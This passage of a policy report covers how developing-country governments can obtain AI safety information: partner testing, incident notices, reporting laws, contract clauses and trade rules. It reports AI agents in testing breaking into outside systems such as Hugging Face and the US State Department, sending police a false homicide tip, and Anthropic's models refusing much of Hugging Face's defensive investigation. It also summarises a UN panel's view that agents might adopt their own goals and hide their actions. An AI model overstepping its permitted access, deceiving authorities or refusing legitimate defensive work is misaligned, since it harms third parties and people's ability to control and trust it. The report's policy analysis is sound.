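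India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, which it planned to run with universities and other research partners. It has not joined the Network, even though the third exercise tested Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which automated graders did worst. Indian membership would improve the Network by adding native speakers with a public mandate, and probably more influence with developers than Kenya or Rwanda has alone.

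The UN's efforts are broader. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 that a UN-supported network for building AI capacity now has 27 centres in five regions, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). He also wants countries to get better at testing AI in their own settings. But the number of centres is a poor measure of testing capacity, because a centre can train hundreds of officials without running a model.

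Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity-building, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges. According to the Berliner Zeitung, the summit's closing declaration names no donors and contains no firm financial commitments. The full sum, split evenly among roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries, would give each about $23 million, which would have to cover testing as well as training, data and computing power. A few shared centres would be a better use of the testing budget than 130 small ones. The summit also discussed regional pools of computing power, which remain a proposal.

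### Relying on a partner, or testing at home

For hacking and similar dangers, most developing governments should rely on a partner's tests. They would then also depend on the partner's access to the model, which even Britain could not take for granted in 2026. Using results from at least two institutes would be safer.

The two scores for Llama's maths showed that a headline score isn't enough, so a government should also ask its partner for the exact model version, settings, instructions to the model and results by language. The Paris Call's proposed public store of results would be much more useful if it included these details. The Network has begun to standardise some of this. Its first guide to good practice, completed in 2026, covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep logs. In a separate paper, Canada's institute argues for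 being as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous material such as weapons questions and successful jailbreaks.

Governments can also check a partner's claims with little work. Suppose a developer or a foreign institute reports that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and Rwanda wants to know whether this holds in Kinyarwanda. With 100 well-translated requests, a true rate of 90% would normally produce a result between 84% and 96%, while a true rate of 55% would produce one between 45% and 65%. These ranges don't overlap, so Rwanda could easily tell the two rates apart. Each grader would need a little more than a working day, at five minutes per answer.

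Such a check can show whether a larger test is needed, though it can't measure small differences or rare failures. France's institute similarly advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds a problem.

To test models for use in clinics and schools, governments need their own testers, or testers from a neighbouring country who speak the same language. Kenya's institute has shown that even four people can do useful work, provided that someone pays them to repeat the tests for the next model.

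## Notice of incidents and dangerous discoveries

Tests show what a model might do, but governments also need to hear when a model has gone wrong in practice or a developer has discovered something dangerous. In 2026, models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI got into the systems of outside organisations, and in December the two companies announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No public record shows a developing government getting an early warning of either.

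### From event to publication

An incident notice is a report to affected parties or authorities that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. The process usually starts when the developer notices a problem. Staff then review the records to work out what the model did and whom it affected. The developer tells the victim, may tell an authority, and finally publishes an account. A government that is neither the victim nor the developer's home authority learns of the incident only when the account is published, and nearly all developing governments are in that position.

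The table gives the dates of the main cases. Most of the dates come from the companies' own reports: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment Anthropic published in September. The State Department dates come from Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and the Philadelphia dates come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

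| Who was affected | Whose model | When it happened | Developer found it | Victim heard | Developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | From 11 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except one still unreached on 30 July | 30 July |
| Unnamed third parties | Anthropic | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
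| US State Department | Anthropic | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Philadelphia police | Anthropic | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

In most of these cases, detection took far longer than any later step. The clearest example is in Philadelphia, where Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the city's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test. Anthropic took 72 days to discover this and another nine to tell the police. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), a spam filter had caught the tip, so it never reached investigators, and the department didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted it.

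The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, and it would still have been 72 days if Anthropic had called the police on the day it found the tip.

Anthropic took even longer, about seven months, to find the January incident. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 test runs, missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar had asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it reported in July were the only ones, and the January incident was a further one.

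Fast notices can also be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly. Anthropic was right to publish early, but a government that read only the July notice would misunderstand what went wrong.

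OpenAI's internal review was the weak point. In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, one team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how important this was.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Tom's Hardware puts the gap between the intrusion and OpenAI's notice at ten days. Until then, Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing who was behind it. It first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because of their safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A national response team in Ghana or Bangladesh could run into the same refusals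 and would be wise to have an open-weight model ready before an attack.

Other victims depended entirely on the developer to tell them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing and might never have found out otherwise.

### Whether any victim was in a developing country

Nobody has publicly identified an affected organisation in a developing country. Hugging Face, the State Department and the Philadelphia police are all American. The only government outside the United States known to be affected is Australia's. An OpenAI agent accessed its health statistics database.

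That doesn't rule out victims elsewhere. Anthropic has not named the organisations in its four hacking incidents. One of those incidents also affected 15 outside computer systems, and Anthropic describes only one of these as belonging to an organisation its model later broke into. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. It said it would notify the services' owners, who might not tell account holders abroad.

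Anthropic left the names of outside organisations out of its October report on the false tip and similar cases because some of them had asked it to, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The request is fair, since publicity can embarrass a victim and attract other attackers. But a ministry in Nairobi can't tell from the report whether a Kenyan bank was affected. Anthropic could have listed the affected countries without naming any organisation, which would reveal little about the victims' identities except in the smallest countries.

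Anthropic told the US government more. It briefed the White House on the cases involving federal, state and local agencies, and notified each agency.

### How the news reached other governments

Thailand, an upper-middle-income country, had a working response team but no early notice. On 28 July, OpenAI added details about other affected services to its public account. Thailand's national team, ThaiCERT, relayed them to Thai readers on 31 July in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). Three days is quick, and a faster team would have gained little, because most of the delay came before OpenAI published anything.

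Public databases have the same limit. The OECD runs an AI incident monitor that any government can read, with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry dated 1 September, covers three organisations and the period from April to July. It could not include the January incident because Anthropic disclosed it eight days later.

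Governments that were not victims probably lost little by hearing late about these incidents, since the activity had stopped by the time the companies published. OpenAI also reported the software flaws its models had found to the software's makers, so governments using that software can benefit from the fixes. A delay would do much more harm if a model were still active, or if criminals had found the same flaws.

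Government testers can cause incidents too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was building new network controls and real-time monitoring. The regional testing centre that Rwanda has proposed would need similar controls and a plan for warning organisations abroad.

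### The UN panel's first brief

On 21 September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the Hugging Face incident. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, named three conditions that could lead to it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three came together in the incident, in a real system rather than a laboratory.

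The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises two readings of what happened. The default reading is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are improving more slowly than the models. The more serious one is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If that is right, safeguards designed today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

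Anthropic's change of mind between July and September is some reason to take the more worrying interpretation seriously. However, in its own cases Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat uncertainty about that outcome as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

The finding most relevant to developing governments is that a local failure could spread across borders. Panel member Qinghua Lu pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which learned to manage high risks partly through incident reporting. Reporting is most useful when someone can compare cases from many sources, because no single company or country is likely to see enough incidents to find the patterns.

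Suppose a certain kind of failure happens independently at each of ten developers, once every two years on average. A developer would need to see the failure at least twice to suspect a pattern, and in any one year it has only about a 9% chance of doing so. Someone who received reports from all ten would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least two failures that year.

The 2026 incidents show how one company's report can tell others what to look for. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin its search two days later. By comparing four cases, Anthropic could see that all of them had occurred in test environments built by the same outside partner. A company with only one such case might have put it down to bad luck. Sharing reports would not, however, have helped with incidents that nobody had detected.

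The UN Economic Commission for Africa republished the panel's announcement in *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together in 2026* (2026), which gave African governments one route to the analysis. The brief came two months after OpenAI's first public account, a reasonable delay for a scientific assessment but too long for a warning.

### Legal deadlines and who receives the reports

California, New York and the EU have each passed laws that require incident reporting. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article about New York's new law for large frontier developers, gives the two state deadlines. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify a number of days, but the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with it does. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident.

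| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State, through an office in its Department of Financial Services |
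| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay" under the Act, and 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in member states |

Anthropic told the police about the false tip nine days after finding it, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's. None of these deadlines would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip. A developer that monitors its models poorly can take months to discover an incident and still report it on time.

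The false tip was probably not reportable in California anyway. SB 53 mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It may not have covered most of the hacking incidents either, since they injured nobody. The EU's code is broader in one respect, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models.

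None of these rules requires a developer to notify a government outside the jurisdiction. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but may pass them to the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, its emergency office must publish an anonymized summary each year. Officials in Lesotho will be able to read it, but perhaps a year after an incident and without learning which company was involved. A report of a serious incident filed in Brussels may reach French authorities, but no one is required to send it to Senegal's.

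On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted 20 false visa applications to the State Department, the White House also demanded disclosure. The leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the unit that oversees AI safety, said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They told Anthropic to be fully transparent with "the entities involved and the public", which on its face would include a foreign ministry whose systems a model had entered. But Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear how the administration would enforce the requirement or penalise companies that did not comply. A developing government that wants a right to notice would have to get it through its own laws or contracts.

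### The cryptography warning of December 2026

None of these deadlines clearly applies to a dangerous discovery that has not yet harmed anyone. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

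The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of sensitive American networks to speed up their move to those standards.

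Britain also learned of the discovery before the public announcement. The US government had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies' statement mentions no government except the US government.

The case for telling so few governments is strong. Replacing cryptography can take years, and an attacker who knew which algorithm was weak would know where to look. Each extra recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each government has a 2% chance of leaking the secret, telling two creates a risk of about 4%, and telling another 130 raises it to about 93%. Governments can also start the recommended move to post-quantum standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí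 zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios, which describes the dilemma as how to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for most safety findings, because even naming the kind of system at risk might reveal which algorithm is weak.

Governments that have not been told the details are still at a disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic know what is weak, and they have brought their own move to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A finance ministry in Accra must either treat all its older cryptography as suspect or guess what to replace first. One of the more useful clues came from the Financial Times, which reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Vendors will update much of the ministry's software, but not its locally built systems.

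Delay also matters for secrets that must last, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once the cryptography fails. Replacing the cryptography in 2029 would not protect diplomatic cables intercepted in 2026.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American networks and gathers intelligence on foreign governments. There is no public evidence that it has exploited these weaknesses. Still, governments that the US has not briefed have reason to worry that another state can read their messages before they know what to fix.

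The companies' reasoning suggests that secrecy offers protection only for a limited time. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their statement, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, attackers may find the weaknesses while many governments are still deciding what to replace.

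Telling only a small group was probably right for the first weeks, but the case for it weakens as rediscovery becomes more likely. The companies gave no date for telling other governments more. In the meantime, a government outside the group can list the systems that rely on older cryptography and start with those that protect long-lived secrets.

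## What a government can require by law or contract

A government that wants a legal right to information from a foreign developer has to create a duty to disclose it. It can do this in three ways: by setting conditions on selling in the country, by including disclosure terms in public purchasing contracts, and by making the developer liable for harm.

Conditions on sale can cover every developer with customers in the country. They can require a developer to publish test results, file documents with a regulator or admit an inspector, and punish refusal with a fine or exclusion from the market. The terms of a government purchase bind only the companies that sign, but they need no new law and can require something as specific as a triage test in Kinyarwanda. Liability mostly produces information after something has gone wrong, when a court can order the developer to hand over its internal records.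 It also gives developers a reason to find faults early, although it may discourage some from looking.

A developer with no sales or assets in a country has little to fear from any of these.

### What the leading markets already require

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has refused. The main duties under California's and New York's laws apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

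The table separates what these rules make public from what only officials receive.

| Rules | What anyone can read | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training content; short versions of the safety framework and model reports, where publishing them helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Technical documentation on request; the full framework and model reports |
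| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The safety framework; a report on each new model with its languages, intended uses, a summary of risk assessments and the role of outside testers | Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The safety framework | Incident reports |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The audits add a check on what developers report about themselves.

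Officials in Kigali can read the published documents as easily as officials in Brussels, but they will find few answers to their questions. The EU Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Under the Commission's template, developers report the amount of data in broad ranges and describe the languages, but need not give each language's share. Rwanda might learn that the training data included some Kinyarwanda, but not whether it was a thousand pages or a million. The list of supported languages that California requires is even weaker, because a developer can call a language supported without showing how well the model handles it.

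California handles secrets well. A developer may cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, but it must keep the full version for five years. It must also say what kind of information it cut and why, so foreign readers at least know that something is missing.

The more detailed evidence goes to officials. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself, using the source code if necessary. As with incident reports, it has no duty to share any of this with governments outside the EU.

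However, these laws generally leave a developer free to give its own documents to another government. A country could therefore require, as a condition of sale or purchase, a copy of whatever the developer has already filed in Brussels or Sacramento. This is probably the least expensive disclosure rule a developing government could write, and the developer could hardly object to the cost, since it has already written the documents. The developer could still object on grounds of secrecy, so a small country would need to show that it can keep the documents confidential. US export controls might also cover some technical details.

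### Brazil's bill

Brazil has the most detailed proposal of any developing country covered here, but it is not yet law. The Senate approved the bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal). On 1 June 2026, the Chamber's speaker, Hugo Motta, said he intended to hold a vote that month (Bernardes, *Câmara deve votar regulamentação de IA ainda em junho, diz Hugo Motta*, 2026). By 5 November, the deputy responsible for the bill had not filed his opinion and the Chamber had set no date for a vote (The Rio Times, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). If the deputies change anything, the bill goes back to the Senate.

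The fullest version of the clauses is the Senate committee's text of December 2024, presented by its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, in *Complementação de Voto*. For general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, a developer would have to do the following before commercial release:

- describe the model;
- document its tests and any risks it could not remove;
- publish a summary of the training data;
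- write technical documentation and instructions clear enough for the companies and public bodies that use the model.

The data summary would be public, but the developer would only have to document its tests, not publish them. Regulators could see more by ordering an audit of a high-risk system, though they would have to keep the findings confidential. Brazil's antitrust agency, Cade, could order developers of high-risk systems to open their training and test datasets, but only to investigate concrete signs of an antitrust violation.

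The bill exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, unless the tests take place in real conditions, so Brazil would learn almost nothing from it about a model like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. The committee text had required developers of generative AI to look for foreseeable risks before commercial release and to show regulators evidence of their precautions if regulators asked. The rapporteur removed that article at the opposition's request before the Senate passed the bill, Brasil de Fato reported.

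The rules for high-risk uses would give the public more information. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) lists these uses, which include some systems that help with medical diagnosis or decide who gets urgent care first. The clinic triage assistant imagined for Rwanda would probably qualify if a Brazilian ministry bought it. Someone would have to assess its effects on people's rights before launch, share the assessment with the health regulator and publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. Public bodies would also have to publish their preliminary risk assessments of the high-risk systems they use.

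Under the committee text, a user that changes a system's purpose counts as its developer. A ministry that turned a general-purpose model into a triage tool might therefore have to write the assessment itself. It could ask Anthropic or OpenAI for the necessary information, but the company could withhold trade secrets. Brazil could address this by requiring the original developer to supply its test results whenever someone adapts its model for a high-risk use.

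The liability clauses are stronger. They would require a judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim was at a disadvantage or the way the system worked made the case too hard to prove. The defendant would then have to show that it was not responsible, and a patient would no longer need to find out what the developer knew. Companies would therefore have a good reason to keep evidence of careful testing and produce it in court.

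Fines could reach R$50 million (about $9 million) per violation, or 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil. A frontier developer could afford that, but regulators could also suspend its system, which would cost it much more in a market of Brazil's size. *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro* (Diniz and Garcia Redondo, 2026) cites OpenAI figures that rank Brazil third worldwide in ChatGPT use, with about 215 million messages a day.

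Most of the law would take effect two years after publication, which would be late 2028 at the earliest, even with a vote this month. The deputies may also choose a narrower law, such as PL 762/2026, a rival bill from February 2026 that concentrates on sectors where mistakes can lead to the loss of lives, rights or essential services.

### Vietnam, India and Kenya

Vietnam has moved faster than Brazil. Its National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. The law took effect on 1 March 2026, with longer deadlines for systems already in use. Suppliers classify their own systems by risk and must notify the science ministry of any they rate medium or high. Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems must have a contact point in Vietnam, which gives officials someone to question.

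Under the law, those officials can require a supplier to explain in general terms what its system is for, how it works and what kinds of data it uses, but they cannot require it to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or the model's parameters. This limit probably matters little for Vietnam, because its regulators have no staff to analyse billions of parameters and could learn more about a product from good test results. The bigger weakness is that the duties depend mainly on how people use a system, so they may not apply to a model that would be dangerous if an attacker used it.

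India has chosen guidelines instead of a new law. The IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published in November 2025, ask companies to publish transparency reports on the risks of harm in the Indian context. Companies may give sensitive or proprietary parts to regulators in confidence. The request is sensible because a report on risks in India could cover Hindi, Telugu and local fraud in a way that a Californian report would not. But a company that ignores it breaks no law. India could make these reports a condition of public purchases without new legislation.

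Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 already requires an organisation planning high-risk processing of personal data to assess its impact and submit the assessment to the regulator 60 days beforehand. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin, an iris-scanning project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, to delete the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. The court found that the project had not carried out an adequate impact assessment.

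So a developing country can enforce disclosure rules against a company run from San Francisco. Worldcoin was an easier target than a frontier developer, though, because it needed people and equipment in Kenya to scan eyes. OpenAI can sell ChatGPT there without either. The data law also covers only personal data, so it would not force a developer to reveal how good a model is at hacking.

### Who pays for the hacked bank

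At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, demanded more than information. She agreed that an AI lab should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government needs an off switch. The Berliner Zeitung quotes her as saying that the power to stop a product must be a condition of buying it. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* describes this as a power to urgently cut off access to models.

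The case for making the lab pay depends on who was running the agent. If the agent escaped from the lab's own test, as OpenAI's did before it broke into Hugging Face, the lab chose the safeguards and holds the logs, while the bank could have done little to prevent the escape, so the lab should pay without the bank having to prove negligence. If a customer had deployed the agent, the customer's instructions and security might be partly to blame.

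Criminals are a harder case, and probably a more common one. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* reports that the security company Straiker found a campaign that targeted more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Attackers used agents built on Claude, Grok and Kimi to steal passwords and customer data. The report does not establish how many of the organisations they breached. Anthropic revoked the credential the attackers had used, and xAI began an investigation.

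If labs had to pay for every such crime, they would in effect insure the world's banks against misuse of the labs' products, and might refuse customers in small countries. A fairer rule would make labs pay only when they ignored clear signs of abuse or lacked reasonable monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model like Kimi can't cut off attackers' access, so its liability would have to focus on what it did before release.

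To meet Mottley's first demand, Barbados would need a law that gives the bank a claim against any lab whose agent breaks in. A purchase contract between the government and a lab wouldn't be enough, because the bank would not be a party to it and the agent might belong to a lab that sells nothing to the government. A contract could add a direct promise from the labs that do sell to the government.

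Such a promise would work like the warranties that Grossman recommended. A break-in is also easier to recognise than a missed emergency in a clinic. Suppose a hacked bank would lose $10 million, and a lab estimates that its agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing this each year. The promise would cost the lab $10,000 a year on average, or 2% of a $500,000 contract. If the chance were one in 20, the cost would equal the whole contract. A lab that believed its own safety claims could afford the promise. A refusal would be a reason to ask more questions, though the lab might refuse simply because it dislikes unlimited risk.

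### What an off switch can do

Any customer can stop using a model by cancelling its account, but an off switch is more useful when a contractor has built the model into a public service, or when agents running on the developer's computers have access to the government's systems. In those cases, the ministry needs to be able to stop the model or agents within minutes, without waiting for a foreign help desk.

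The switch would stop only what the government had bought. It would not affect a criminal in another country using the same model against Barbados. Using the switch could also cause harm if a hospital or tax office had no fallback, so the government should rehearse it.

The contract also has to cover the possibility that the US government orders a cut-off of access, as it did in June. A ministry cannot negotiate that power away, but it can ask for refunds, help with moving to another supplier, and the return of its data and logs.

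### Clauses for a purchase contract

The table sketches the terms that a ministry could put in a contract. The time limits are illustrative.

| Subject | What the developer promises | What gives the promise force |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | To answer a fixed list, marking each important test as published, withheld or never run | A false answer lets the ministry cancel and recover its money |
| Testing | To let the ministry test the exact version it is buying and publish the results | The ministry pays only after the test |
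| Changes | To give 30 days' notice of changes to the model or safeguards, except for urgent security fixes | The ministry can leave without a fee |
| Off switch | To stop every agent and all access within minutes, then return data and logs | The ministry holds the access keys |
| Break-ins | To pay if an agent under its control enters any system in the country without permission | Insurance or a bank guarantee, and a duty to keep logs |
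| Disputes | To accept arbitration in a neutral country | Courts abroad can enforce the award |

Most small governments should rely first on the promises they can enforce without going to court. A ministry that holds the keys to a system can stop it, and one that has not yet paid can withhold payment. But withheld payments are useful only for small failures. Holding back 10% of a $500,000 contract gives the ministry $50,000, which would cover very little of the losses from a hacked bank, so the contract also needs insurance or a guarantee for large losses.

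The clause on disputes matters because an arbitration award is easier to collect abroad than a fine. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, so Barbados may be able to collect a fine only from the assets the company has there. The United States and Barbados are among more than 170 parties to the New York Convention, a treaty that obliges courts to enforce arbitration awards with limited exceptions. The contract should also let a bank or other victim claim directly, since otherwise only the ministry could go to arbitration.

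Responsibility for a break-in can also be hard to prove, because the victim may not know whose agent did it, as Hugging Face at first did not. The duty to keep logs would help an investigator who already suspected a particular lab, but a victim who could not identify the attacker would still depend on the responsible lab coming forward.

A developer would probably refuse several of these terms from a buyer as small as Barbados. Governments could agree to use a common contract, and the obvious group for Barbados is CARICOM, the Caribbean Community. In May 2025, Mottley said regulating AI would be a major issue for the bloc, according to the Caribbean Broadcasting Corporation's *Call for balanced AI regulation across CARICOM* (2025). Joint terms would spread the legal costs and make it harder for a developer to push countries into weaker terms one at a time. The combined market would still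 be small, so the group should first ask for things that take a developer little effort, such as notice of changes and copies of documents it has already written.

### Withdrawal, pressure and weak regulators

Mottley argued in Bridgetown that only governments willing to regulate and legislate can rein in the concentration of power, according to dpa-AFX, but willingness is not enough if a company can leave. In 2025, after a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta, the company warned that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country. It did not shut them down, but it had tens of millions of users to lose in a country of more than 200 million people. A frontier developer would lose far less by leaving Barbados, and its departure would also hurt local businesses that depended on its models.

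Refusing to sell to the government is even easier, because the company can keep its private customers. Governments therefore get more from requirements that several developers can meet. If only one developer can meet them, it can set the terms of the contract, and if none can, the government gets neither the model nor the information.

The developer's home government can also apply pressure. In July 2026, the US Trade Representative announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods after an inquiry that covered digital trade. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (2026) reports that 20 Republican members of Congress then asked for trade talks to include a Brazilian bill on competition between large technology platforms. The tariff announcement had not named that bill, so the link between them is less direct.

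Brazil's lower house passed the competition bill anyway on 3 December. Veja's *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs* notes that the bill would require the companies it covers to keep an office and a representative in Brazil. That would make orders easier to deliver and enforce. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) says that Google's parent company and Microsoft could fall under the bill, which now goes to the Senate. It is less clear whether OpenAI or Anthropic would, because the competition agency must also consider a company's market power. The vote shows that American pressure doesn't always succeed, but Brazil can absorb a tariff much more easily than Lesotho could.

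A government that passes a good law still has to enforce it. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, argued that regulations go unenforced without dedicated agencies, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Brazil plans to divide the work among its existing regulators for health, telecoms, banking and other sectors, coordinated by its data protection authority. This avoids building a new agency and uses staff who know their sectors, but few of them will know how to judge a frontier developer's safety tests. Smaller countries may also lack these sector regulators.

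A government with few inspectors should therefore favour duties that anyone can check. If the law requires a developer to publish a particular document, a journalist can see whether it has done so, whereas a document sent in confidence to an understaffed regulator may go unread. Brazil's bill would let regulators share the technical work by making agreements to recognise assessments from other countries.

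### Source code in trade agreements

Some governments have already promised in trade agreements not to demand certain information. One of the broadest clauses is in the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020. It bars all three governments from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of importing, selling or using the software.

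The exception lets a regulator or court obtain the code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. If a frontier model harmed patients in Mexico, for example, investigators there could ask for the code. But a Mexican law requiring every developer to hand over its code before selling a model would probably break the agreement.

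The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement whose members include Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and Vietnam, has a narrower ban. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Companies can still agree to provide source code in commercially negotiated contracts. The United States is not a member, so American companies can't rely on this clause as Canadian or Japanese companies can.

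The United States has since sought similar promises directly from developing countries. In a trade agreement signed with the United States in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to require American companies to hand over source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. A developer might argue that "proprietary knowledge" includes unpublished safety tests. The agreement's future became uncertain in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Malaysia had been trying to reduce.

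Trade agreement clauses that protect only source code restrict governments less than critics sometimes fear. The code used to train and run a model is only a small part of what a government needs to know. Test results, incident records, language coverage and a summary of the training data are not source code, and neither USMCA nor the CPTPP clearly bars a government from demanding them. A model's weights are harder to classify because they are numbers produced by training, not instructions written by a programmer. A government that required access to them could expect a dispute.

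A government takes less legal risk when it requires disclosure through its purchasing contracts than when it does so by law. The digital trade chapters of USMCA and the CPTPP exclude government procurement, so a Mexican or Vietnamese ministry can ask for code, weights or test records in a contract even where its parliament could not require them from every seller. A government negotiating a new trade agreement should keep that exclusion and an exception for regulators that covers both routine safety checks and investigations after something has gone wrong.

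## Proposals for international disclosure rules

A government that cannot get information through its own laws and contracts may do better under rules that many countries share. In autumn 2026, political leaders put forward three sets of proposals for such rules, none of them legally binding.

| Text | Who backed it at launch | Later count | Developing countries at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission | 32 states and the Commission, shortly before 23 November | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye |
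| Paris Call for AI safety and security, 9 November | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil society groups | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, on 23 November | None |
| Bridgetown call, 23 November | Barbados and the UN, as hosts | No list of supporters | Barbados |

### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the earliest of these texts as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories make three requests:

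1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
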